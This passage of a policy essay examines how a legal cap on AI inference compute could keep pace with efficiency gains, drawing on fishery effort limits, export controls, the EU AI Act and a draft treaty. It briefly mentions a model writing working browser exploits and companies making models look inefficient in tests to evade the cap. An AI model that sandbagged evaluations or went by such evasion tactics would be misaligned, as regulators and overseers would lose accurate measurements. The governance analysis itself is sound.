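The limits also covered the gear on each boat. Under the 1995 management plan, an owner needed gear units based on the vessel's size and engine power, as Wang and Wang (2012) describe in *A Retrospective Evaluation of Sustainable Yields for Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery*. In 2000, managers redefined the units as lengths of headrope, the rope along the top of a net's mouth, so an owner's units limited how many metres of net the owner could tow.

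Engine power no longer counted towards the units. Parker, Deng and colleagues (2023) report in *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series* that the average engine rose from 378 kilowatts in 2008 to 450 in 2022, and the most powerful from 495 to 691. Owners also switched to thinner netting, which probably drags less. The area of seabed that the fleet's nets could sweep in a given time rose by an estimated 32% between 2008 and 2021, based on an engineering model.

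The largest change in gear was a return to towing four nets. Most trawlers towed four until 1987. Managers then banned the practice, and boats towed two until about 2006, when managers allowed four again to make the fishery more profitable. The share of boats towing four nets rose from 28% in 2008 to 96% by 2021.

Before lifting the ban, managers commissioned a study of how much headrope an owner should give up in exchange for the extra nets so that total effort stayed the same. It estimated that four nets would catch 19% to 26% more at the same engine power, and 10% to 16% more at the same speed. Neither condition held, and Parker and colleagues think the real gain was probably larger. Aguirre's conversion factors between number formats could fail for a similar reason, because a factor that is right for today's chips would be wrong if designers also improved something else, such as memory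 speed.

Cuts in the permitted length of net also had less effect than their size suggests. Managers reduced the permitted length by 25% in 2005. A boat with smaller nets can tow them faster and stretch them wider, and many in the industry believed the fleet was already doing this.

### Measuring creep in the prawn fleet

AFMA's scientists correct for all this with an official estimate of fishing power. They start from the daily catches in boats' logbooks and fit an equation of the form

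log(catch) = effects of year, season and area + effect of hours trawled + effects of vessel and equipment.

In the fitted equation, the effect of each year represents how plentiful the prawns were. The scientists use the equation to predict what boats would have caught if the stock had stayed at its 1984 level, which separates changes in the fleet from changes in the number of prawns. The resulting index of fishing power rose sixfold from 1970 to 2021, or about 3.6% a year. By this measure, 52 boats in 2021 had the catching power of about 310 boats in 1970. Part of the increase comes from longer working days.

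To assess the stock, the scientists multiply the days fished by this index of fishing power, which is set to 1 for 1993. If the index has risen to 1.5, then 5,000 boat-days count as 7,500. The effective cap makes the same kind of correction for computation.

The index depends partly on judgment. New equipment usually spreads through the fleet within about three years, so scientists can't use data from those years to separate the effect of better boats from that of more plentiful prawns. They therefore fix some effects in advance, using the engineering model and values agreed with the industry. The effects set this way account for about 70% of the measured rise. In earlier tests, fixing the effects always gave higher fishing power than estimating them from catches. Parker and colleagues also question whether a device that boats adopted three decades ago should still count for as much as when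 it was new.

Anyone estimating g would face the same difficulty when most providers adopted a technique within a few months, because few services without it would remain for comparison.

### What the cuts achieved and cost

The limits worked when managers used a measured index and made deep cuts. An assessment in 2000 found that both main species of tiger prawn had fallen below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. Managers set out to rebuild them by the end of 2006. Boat-days spent on tiger prawns fell from 12,736 in 2000 to 6,983 in 2006, and the 2006 assessment found that both stocks had recovered. Managers then loosened the limit, allowing 33% more gear for the 2008 tiger prawn season.

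Wang and Wang argue that the last round of fleet cuts went too far. They estimate that a fleet kept at its 2005 size of 89 boats would have caught 40% more tiger prawns from 2006 to 2009 and earned an extra A$17 million before crew costs, while the stock stayed healthy. They accept that too much caution may have been reasonable, given the record of overfishing elsewhere. The disagreement arose in a fishery that had decades of catch data and its own model of creep.

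Removing boats was also expensive. Wang and Wang put the price of buying out a boat at A$400,000. Owners held legal rights to fish, so managers needed either their agreement or the power to take those rights away. Companies that had built data centres as large as a legal cap allowed would likewise have reason to oppose a later cut or ask for compensation.

The same risk exists in the Indian Ocean tuna fishery, where controls are less complete. *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity* studied French boats that set their nets around floating objects, which attract fish. The boats made more of these sets even as the stocks of yellowfin and skipjack tuna declined. The paper warns that investment in better vessels, sometimes with government subsidies, can undermine a programme meant to cut capacity or effort.

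### Switching to limits on catch

A limit on catch avoids much of the problem because it restricts the amount of fish caught, however efficient the boats become. Scherrer and Galbraith use the example of Alaska, which relies mainly on strict catch quotas. Since the late 1980s, average fishing mortality there has stayed near 30% of the level that would give the largest sustainable catch, even though the boats' equipment has improved greatly.

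The Northern Prawn Fishery was also due to switch from effort limits to tradable catch quotas, and in 2012 Wang and Wang expected the quotas to start that year. In August 2013, AFMA decided to keep the effort limits, mainly because banana prawn numbers vary so much from year to year. Jarrett, Knuckey and colleagues (2023) explain in *NPF Tiger Prawn Fishery Adaptation Strategy Workshop Report* that monsoon rainfall largely determines these numbers. A quota set before a good season could force boats to leave a large and valuable catch in the water. Jarrett and colleagues surveyed 37 people involved in the fishery and found general support for keeping the existing tools.

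One of those tools does measure the catch, closing the tiger prawn season early if the average drops below 350 kilograms per boat per day. But this fixed trigger also loosens over time, because better boats can catch 350 kilograms when prawns are scarcer. If fishing power rose by 3.6% a year for ten years, the trigger might not take effect until prawns were about 30% scarcer than the level that would have triggered it at the start. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* describes a real case in which traps with an inner chamber, used from the 1980s, kept more of the lobsters that entered them, and the better catches hid a continuing decline in the stock.

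Catch limits still need enforcement, which gets harder as catchability rises because a boat that breaks the rules earns more from each extra day. Scherrer and Galbraith simulated this with catchability growing at 5% a year and managers adjusting the target perfectly. Under weak enforcement, global catches stayed high until the middle of the century and then fell to about 50 million tonnes a year by 2100, roughly a third of what strong enforcement allowed in 2050. Profits and catches looked healthy for decades while fish stocks shrank. The same incentive would apply to an inference cap, since each operation above the limit becomes more valuable as efficiency improves.

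Governments can also forbid a technology, as Australia did with four-net rigs. Hoyle cites an extreme case in the Dutch herring fishery, where the law prevented technical change and a historian found almost no innovation for more than 300 years. Barnett's proposal to restrict research on AI efficiency has the same aim. It would be much harder to enforce, because a better training method can be a few lines of code, which are harder for an inspector to detect than a forbidden net on a boat.

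### Limits of the comparison

Fishing and AI differ most in how fast efficiency improves. The table shows how long creep in fishing takes to match one year of efficiency gains in AI, both at the threefold rate inferred from the prices of open-weight models and at Tadepalli's pooled rate of 2.5-fold.

| Estimate of creep | Yearly rise | Years to match a 3-fold gain | Years to match a 2.5-fold gain |
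|---|---|---|---|
| Palomares and Pauly | 2% | 55 | 46 |
| Eigaard and colleagues | 3.2% | 35 | 29 |
| Northern Prawn Fishery, 1970 to 2021 | 3.6% | 31 | 26 |
| Simulation of global catches | 5% | 23 | 19 |

Hoyle cites research on 1,757 fields of technology, in which the fastest-improving fields almost always depended on software. Fishing power depends mostly on hulls, engines and nets, which owners replace slowly, while a provider can replace an AI model in a day.

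Delays in measuring efficiency gains that do little harm in a fishery would defeat an inference cap. When AFMA's scientists estimate the effect of new equipment, they leave out the two most recent years because owners take time to report changes. Fishing power rises by about 7% in two years. At 2.5-fold a year, AI efficiency rises more than sixfold in the same period, about as much as the prawn fleet's fishing power rose in 51 years.

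Fishing is also limited by the fish stock, because a fleet that catches too much lowers its next catch. Managers can see the damage in surveys and correct it later. Hoyle notes that the world's boats caught less per unit of engine power and time at sea in 2012 than in 1950, because fish had become scarcer faster than boats had improved. Running an AI system depletes no comparable stock, so its output keeps growing with efficiency. A depleted prawn stock can also recover in a few years, whereas the runaway that Aguirre fears might leave no chance to correct the limit afterwards.

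An AI regulator also could not easily follow Alaska and limit output instead. Inspectors can weigh a catch on the dock and compare it with last year's, but AI capability has no agreed unit. If the regulator counted tokens, a page of small talk would count as much as a page of working code.

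## Lowering the cap on a schedule

A government that can't measure what AI systems produce can still lower the cap as efficiency improves. The effective cap, which restates the legal limit in the technology of the year it took effect, is the legal limit multiplied by gᵗ. To keep it at its starting value C₀, lawmakers have to reduce the legal limit to

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. The yearly cut is therefore 1 − 1/g, which is 33% if g is 1.5, 60% if g is 2.5 and 87% if g is 7.5. At the central rate of 2.5, Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would fall to 4 × 10¹⁹ after one year and to about 10¹⁸ after five. In his plan, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is the level at which a cluster comes under closer verification and needs regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing.

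### Who decides each cut

The law could lower the cap by a fixed percentage each year. This is the simplest downward ratchet, a rule that lowers the cap over time and doesn't let it rise again without a new decision. Companies would know years ahead how much computation they could use, and the cap would keep falling even if politicians lost interest. But legislators would have to choose the percentage before anyone knew how fast efficiency would improve.

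They could instead leave the decision to an agency. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would agree limits with its member countries, which would then make them legally binding. The agency could lower a limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seemed safe, for instance once developers could offer provable guarantees. Aguirre sets no timetable or formula, so the cap would stay where it was until the agency acted. Chips would report their computation directly to the agency, but those reports wouldn't show how much useful work each FLOP did.

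A third design lowers the cap in response to an event, such as the discovery of a much better algorithm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, includes a similar emergency rule for its limits on training. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Each member has a veto, so either country could end an emergency cut by refusing to approve it. If the cut instead stayed in force until both countries agreed to lift it, neither could end it alone, but a false alarm could then keep the limit too low for years.

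Governments can also set the first limit lower than they need to. MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a third of what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. A buffer of factor B lasts

ln B ÷ ln g years,

so if the computation needed for training falls to a third each year, a threefold buffer lasts one year. The treaty also restricts research, which should make the buffer last longer.

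### The cost of a wrong rate

Suppose legislators assume that efficiency grows by a factor of s each year, and it really grows by g. The legal limit after t years is C₀ ÷ sᵗ, and the effective cap is

(C₀ ÷ sᵗ) × gᵗ = C₀ × (g ÷ s)ᵗ.

If s is 2.5 and g is 4, the cap is about 10 times too loose after five years (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5). If s is 4 and g is 2.5, it is about 10 times too tight. The legal limit would then be about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or roughly 100 H100s, although a limit of about 1,000 would have kept the effective cap constant.

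The table shows the error for a schedule that assumes 2.5-fold growth.

| True yearly growth | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 times too tight | 4.6 times too tight | 13 times too tight |
| 2.5-fold | On target | On target | On target |
| 4-fold | 1.6 times too loose | 4.1 times too loose | 10 times too loose |
| 7.5-fold | 3 times too loose | 27 times too loose | 243 times too loose |

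Even a poor schedule is usually better than none. If efficiency grew 4-fold a year, a fixed cap would be about 1,000 times too loose after five years, while a cap lowered 2.5-fold a year would be about 10 times too loose. In general, if efficiency grows g-fold a year and the schedule lowers the cap s-fold a year, the schedule ends up closer to the target than a fixed cap, measured as a ratio, when s is less than g². For an s of 2.5, this is true for any g above about 1.6. At the low estimate of 1.5 for g, the schedule does slightly worse, because after five years it would be 13 times too tight, while a fixed cap would be 7.6 times too loose.

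A cap that is too loose could permit the runaway that Aguirre fears, while one that is too tight takes useful services away from people and eventually applies to ordinary users. A government that worried mainly about a runaway would choose an s above its best estimate of g.

Regular reviews can limit how far the error compounds. If an agency corrected the cap every two years, a schedule with s at 2.5 and g at 4 would never be more than about 2.6 times too loose. But the agency would have to know how much efficiency had improved since the last review. The 90% interval that Gundlach and colleagues give for inference efficiency on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which compounds to between 2.3-fold and 46-fold over two years.

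### Steps, delays and sudden gains

A cap cut once a year is on target only on the day of the cut. At the central rate, it is too loose by a factor of 2.5 just before the next cut and by a factor of about 1.6 on average. Monthly cuts of about 7% would keep the excess below 8%. A continuous schedule, C₀ × e^(−rt) with r = ln g, would lower the cap by about 0.25% a day and remove the excess if the assumed rate were right.

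Smaller steps would also be easier on companies. Under a cap on rated capacity, an operator with 100,000 H100s would have to disconnect 60,000 of them on the day of the first yearly cut, but only about 250 on the first day of a daily schedule. But inspectors would have to check compliance more often. MIRI's treaty would have countries update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days, which would fit quarterly cuts of about 20%. A cap on operations performed could fall more smoothly, because operators could comply by running their chips less.

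Reviews add a delay because developers must first adopt a new technique, researchers must measure its effect, and officials must propose a cut and get it approved. If this takes L years, the cap is too loose by a factor of g^L when the cut takes effect. At the central rate, that factor is about four for an 18-month delay. An agency could size each cut for the date it takes effect, but that would again require a forecast.

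No schedule works well against a sudden gain in efficiency. The transformer is estimated to have made training 7.2 times as efficient. If a single invention did the same for inference, a schedule that assumed 2.5-fold growth a year would take more than two years to catch up, even with no other progress. MIRI's researchers caution that such jumps may come with little warning. A company could also keep its discovery secret. An emergency cut to the cap would be the fastest response, but it could not happen until someone outside the company noticed the gain.

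### US export controls on computers

Governments that limit computing speed have mostly faced pressure to raise the limits. The United States requires licences to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that presidents revised the threshold seven times from 1993 to January 2002 and raised it nearly a thousandfold in all. That is about 2.4-fold a year over eight years, almost exactly as fast as an inference cap would have to fall at the central rate.

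The threshold was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO explained in 1998 that MTOPS measures a computer's raw speed, not its performance on a particular task, so the threshold resembles a cap on rated capacity. GAO reported that in August 2000 the president announced a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS for countries like Russia and China. By January 2002, it had reached 190,000, nearly seven times as high.

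Officials argued that computers below each new threshold had become too widely available to control. That is a reasonable argument for raising a limit meant to catch only unusually powerful computers, but they often had little evidence for it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that a 1996 increase had relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for this claim.

The 2002 increase followed a letter from a computer industry coalition. The government predicted that ten companies would soon be selling 32-processor Intel Itanium servers, which came close to the new threshold. When GAO contacted the companies, only one was making them. In 2001, exporters filed only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old threshold of 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15.

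The law required the president to assess the potential military uses of the newly freed computers and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that his report did neither properly. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the new level on the market and on what it believed it could control. The Commerce Department replied that it had conducted a thorough review, while the State Department argued that buyers could link smaller computers together anyway.

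Legal requirements slowed the increases but did not stop them. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the government's 2002 report on export controls, notes that a waiting period imposed by Congress delayed part of the August 2000 change until the next fiscal year.

The United States also acted alone in 2002. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, still had a threshold of 28,000. They revised their shared list that December, and the US government updated its own rules to match a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The revision raised the shared threshold to the American figure of 190,000. If one large country raised its inference cap, others could feel similar pressure to follow. A year's delay in adopting a cut would leave the cap 2.5 times too loose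 at the central rate.

### The EU's training threshold

The European Union already has a rule for adjusting a computation threshold as algorithms improve. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

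But "the state of the art" can justify lowering the threshold, because better algorithms make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more capable each year, or raising it, because larger training budgets bring more models above it. The European Commission says the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, so a model as capable as today's best could eventually fall below the threshold because others had overtaken it.

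Governments have mainly pushed to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's MLex report *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

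The Commission can make the change without a new law. Chapter XI of the EU AI Act gives it this power for five years from August 2024, with automatic renewal unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Either body can also block an amendment within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. At the central rate, a six-month wait would loosen an inference cap by a factor of 1.6. The vague goal is a bigger problem. A law that lets officials adjust an inference cap should define the aim as holding the capability of systems constant. Otherwise, officials could raise the cap whenever the industry grew.

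Governments have sometimes accepted deep cuts in arms treaties. MIRI's researchers cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But those treaties set a final number, and Australia's prawn managers could loosen their limits once stocks had recovered. An inference cap would have to keep falling as long as efficiency kept improving.

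### Restricting efficiency research

A falling cap also gets harder to enforce. MIRI's researchers think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect data centres with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the central rate, a cap equal to 100,000 H100s would fall to 10,000 after two and a half years, 1,000 after five and 100 after seven and a half. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, the cap would take more than 11 years to reach 1,000.

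MIRI's treaty would therefore restrict the research itself. A division of the treaty's technical body would classify sensitive work as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled work, and nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited work. The restrictions would cover training methods that need far less computation, ways to train models outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

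The treaty text mentions the computation needed to develop AI systems, but not to run them. Although the drafters' notes include better algorithms for inference, a regulator who wanted to protect an inference cap would need the treaty itself to cover them. Otherwise, work on attention methods that need less computation or on longer-lasting caches might continue freely.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so limiting one still allows progress through the other. It also raises the concern that an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation than today's models. The paper argues that much better algorithms probably exist, because current models need far more data than people do to learn.

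MIRI's researchers argue that such a ban could be enforced because the most important work depends on a small group, despite the objection that a few people with ordinary computers can do useful research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work well, though they list progress in algorithms among the main difficulties in verifying any AI agreement.

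Inspectors would also check that training runs above 10²² FLOP used only approved techniques, so a new method might expose banned research. These checks would help much less with inference, because engineers can improve batching or caching without training anything. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, far more than governments could easily interview. MIRI's researchers concede that small projects could escape notice.

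AI systems that do research are another difficulty. MIRI's researchers admit that it is much harder to check that an existing system isn't doing dangerous research than to check that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing systems were capable enough for this to matter much. AI now does far more of the leading companies' research and programming than it did then, so a ban would also have to control what people use AI systems for.

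The other main objection is that the ban would limit scientific freedom. MIRI's researchers agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and say they want the ban to be as narrow as possible, though it may have to be fairly broad within AI. They point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. *The Progressive* planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped its case against the magazine in 1979, before the Supreme Court could rule.

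Cryptography is probably a closer comparison, because it was useful to many ordinary businesses. The United States used arms export rules to hold back the private development and use of cryptography, but stopped doing so in 1996. Efficiency research is at least as useful commercially, since it lowers the cost of every AI service.

MIRI's researchers respond to the charge that such powers could help authoritarian governments by arguing that the race to superintelligence is worse, because as few as one to ten people could end up controlling the technology. They suggest narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries and transparency. But they compare the whole treaty with no treaty, which doesn't show that a research ban would be safer for political freedom than a falling cap without a ban.

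A ban could be useful even if it only slowed progress. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the cap would need to fall by 33% a year instead of 60%. Legislators would have to slow the schedule to match, because continued cuts of 60% a year would leave the cap 13 times too tight after five years.

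## Tying the cap to measured capability

Under a capability-indexed cap, the regulator measures at each review how far the computation needed to match a fixed set of older AI models has fallen, and lowers the cap by the same proportion. A schedule instead lowers the cap at a rate that lawmakers guess in advance.

The version described here is illustrative, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose something close to it in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want to limit training computation and suggest adjusting the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. They don't give a formula or specify which tests to use.

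### How the index works

1. In the year the law takes effect, the regulator chooses a few reference models, keeps working copies of them, and records their scores on a fixed set of tasks.
2. It measures F(0), the fewest operations per task with which any available system matches those scores.
3. At each review it repeats the measurement with every system then available, which gives F(t).
4. It sets the new cap at C(t) = C₀ × F(t) ÷ F(0).

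If F falls from 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per task, a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s drops to 2 × 10¹⁹. A company at the limit can complete 10,000 such tasks a second both before and after the change. When F falls steadily by a factor of g a year, the formula gives the same cap as a schedule based on the correct value of g, C₀ ÷ gᵗ, but nobody has to know g beforehand.

This version suits a cap on operations performed. For a cap on rated capacity, F has to be the chips' rated speed multiplied by the time they spend on a task, so that gains from batching count too.

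For some narrow systems, the measurement is easy. For example, *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) reports that the computation an image-recognition model needs to label a photograph fell from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations in less than a year, while accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.4%. F therefore fell at least 1.7-fold, and probably further, since the newer model was also more accurate. For closed language models, the regulator would need the companies' own counts of operations.

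### Choosing the tasks and their weights

Suppose the reference tasks fall into three groups, and that after a few years matching the old scores takes half the original computation for short questions, a fifth for software and a tenth for mathematics. With equal weights, the average share still needed is

(1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.27,

so the cap falls from 10²⁰ to 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The table compares this with other rules. The last three columns give the effective cap for each group, which is the new cap multiplied by that group's efficiency gain.

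| Rule | New cap | Short questions (2-fold gain) | Software (5-fold) | Mathematics (10-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 60% weight on short questions, 20% on each other group | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 60% weight on mathematics, 20% on each other group | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Geometric mean of the three gains | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
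| Fastest-falling group only | 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |

The same measurements thus support caps that differ by a factor of 3.6, and companies would lobby for a basket of tasks that show slow improvement.

If each group is weighted by its initial share of computation, the average leaves a company exactly enough computation to repeat its original mix of work. But the company can change the mix. Under equal weights, a company that switched entirely to mathematics could do 2.7 times as much of it as the original cap allowed.

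Following the fastest-falling group prevents this but cuts the capacity for short questions by four-fifths. It also exaggerates random error. If all three gains were actually threefold but the regulator measured them as 2, 3 and 4.5, the rule would use 4.5 and set the cap a third too low. AI research tasks would be the most relevant basket for the runaway that Aguirre fears, but their efficiency is among the hardest to measure.

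### What price indices can teach

Statistical offices have long dealt with similar problems with consumer price indexes, which track the cost of a fixed basket of goods. The weighted average above does the same for computation instead of money.

A fixed basket of benchmarks goes out of date. Epoch AI finds that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum. A regulator can still look for the smallest system that reaches the old score on a saturated test. But the old tasks gradually stop resembling the work that matters, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls more slowly the longer ago that level was first reached.

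Statisticians handle this by chaining. They introduce a new basket, measure both baskets on the same date, and multiply the changes together. If the computation needed for the first basket falls 5-fold in two years, and the computation needed for its replacement falls 4-fold in the next two, the cap falls 20-fold. If the regulator had kept the first basket, and the computation it needed had only halved in the second period, the cap would have fallen 10-fold. Chaining also multiplies errors, so if each of five links is 20% too low, the cap ends up at about a third of its proper level.

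New products cause a different problem. Some official indices compare each product's price only with its own earlier price, which is how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software, according to Zhu. That method misses most of the progress in AI, which comes from new models rather than price cuts on old ones. An index for the cap would fail in the same way if it tracked only how much computation each existing model used, so it has to include any new system that matches the old scores.

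### Frozen models and a moving frontier

The cap could rise if the regulator used each year's best model as the reference, because record scores have required more computation each year. If this year's best model needed four times as many operations per task as last year's, the formula would quadruple the cap.

The frontier's pace also depends on which company is leading. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong breaks down Epoch AI's capability index by developer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and the overall frontier followed whichever of the two was ahead.

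There is still a reasonable case for a moving threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that the EU's threshold cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as algorithms improve. That works for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but a hard limit set this way would loosen whenever the whole industry advanced.

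A serious weakness of frozen models is that they can't be used to measure abilities none of them had. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A basket from the time of GPT-4 would be unlikely to include such a task. The regulator could add it later by chaining, but only after some system had succeeded at it. If the largest investors reach new capabilities first, as Pilz and colleagues expect, that system would probably belong to a company near the cap.

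How much tying the cap to measured capability helps depends on the danger. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the AI workforce is the physical computation available multiplied by its efficiency. If the cap were tied to an index that perfectly tracked efficiency on research tasks, the computation allowed would fall as fast as efficiency rose, and the AI workforce would stay constant. Total research capacity could then never exceed the human staff plus this constant workforce, however many tasks AI learned to do, so progress couldn't keep accelerating. In this model, a fixed cap only delays the acceleration.

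The result holds only if the cap covers all the computation used for AI research, not just each system separately. The model also represents new abilities only as a growing share of existing research tasks, so it would barely apply to a system that could do kinds of research no human can.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a yardstick

A regulator could avoid building its own basket by using a composite scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

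1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. At a capability of 150, the expected score is 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult on this scale but differ in a.

Epoch AI fixes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. F(t) could be the fewest operations that any model rated 150 or above needs to complete a standard set of tasks. The regulator would have to measure those operations separately, because the ECI contains no data on computation. New benchmarks can extend the scale as old ones saturate, and Claude Fable 5.2 has already reached 174.

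The ECI isn't built for legal use, though. Epoch AI warns that values shift as new results arrive, even for models whose own data haven't changed, and that it may revisit the two reference points. A law that used the ECI would have to specify one version of its method and data.

Epoch AI replaced the method in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presents a version that better estimates the uncertainty of each score. That uncertainty matters when a regulator must decide whether a small model really matches the reference. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5. The frontier takes almost three months to rise by that much at its recent pace of 14 points a year.

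Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) pointed out a weakness in the new version in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The formula never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI, the formula links 99.9% to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but 99% to one only 22 points above it. The seemingly minor choice of which value to use could therefore change the scores of strong models, and a company near a legal limit would have reason to contest that choice.

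A single number also doesn't show what a system is good at. A specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field, which would be dangerous to miss if that field were AI research. A high ECI doesn't guarantee useful work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, not even the two with the highest ECI, met its standard for employees.

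### Where the measurement could fail

Tying the cap to measured capability gives companies a reason to hide efficiency gains. If a company publishes a method that halves the computation per task, the cap halves and the company can do no more work than before. If it keeps the method secret, it can do twice as much work under the old cap. A company could also make a model look inefficient during a test by letting it reason for longer than necessary.

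Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's benchmark results with the computation it declares. That check is meant to catch developers who declare too little, but here they would declare too much. Inspectors would do better to count completed tasks. Under a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a company that needed 10¹⁶ FLOP per task could complete at most 10,000 tasks a second, so one that completed 30,000 must need at most a third as much computation per task. But inspectors would have to know the tasks were equally hard, which means looking at what customers ask for. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs.

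If test questions leak into training data, a small model can match the reference's score without being as capable, and the cap falls too far. Zhu found signs consistent with such leaks in six of the nine older benchmarks he could test.

Leaked questions distort a frozen index less than a price index like his, because a frozen index uses only whether a system passes the reference score, not by how much. But F(t) depends on the system that passes with the least computation, so one small model with inflated scores can distort it. To prevent this, the regulator should write new, secret questions for each review. These may be easier or harder than the old ones, so it should also run the preserved reference models on them and use the resulting scores as the standard. The regulator therefore needs the models themselves, not just a record of their results. Testing a closed model through its developer's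 service would also show the developer the questions.

A model's score depends on its instructions, the software around it and how many attempts it gets. If testers set up the reference models carelessly in the first year, they record scores that are too low. A small model can later match those scores easily, and part of the apparent efficiency gain is only better testing.

Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with consistent, documented settings, which makes scores easier to compare. But identical settings can understate a new model's capability, because it may need different tools to do its best. Better tools should count as efficiency under the cap, since they let a company get more from the same operations. The regulator should therefore get the best performance it can from the reference models once, at the start, and then compare new systems with that result using the best tools available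 at the time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* still lists like-for-like comparison of scores as future work.

Companies use new techniques internally before they release them, even when they aren't deliberately hiding anything. If the best private methods are a year ahead of the systems the regulator can test, the cap is 2.5 times too loose at the central rate. The law could require companies to submit unreleased systems, but inspectors would have to know the systems existed. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because capability tests are imprecise. A margin of 2.5 times would cover a one-year lead, but it would also penalise every company that has only the public methods.

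Frequent reviews can shorten the delay. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a computation threshold needs updating. At the central rate, efficiency grows by about 17% in two months, which is probably smaller than the error in a single measurement.

### Licensing by capability instead

If regulators can measure capability well enough to run an index, they might drop the computation cap and license systems by capability instead. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* includes such licences alongside the caps. The requirements rise with capability, from notifying the authorities to giving quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development starts. An expert virology system would go in a higher tier even if it were narrow and took no action of its own.

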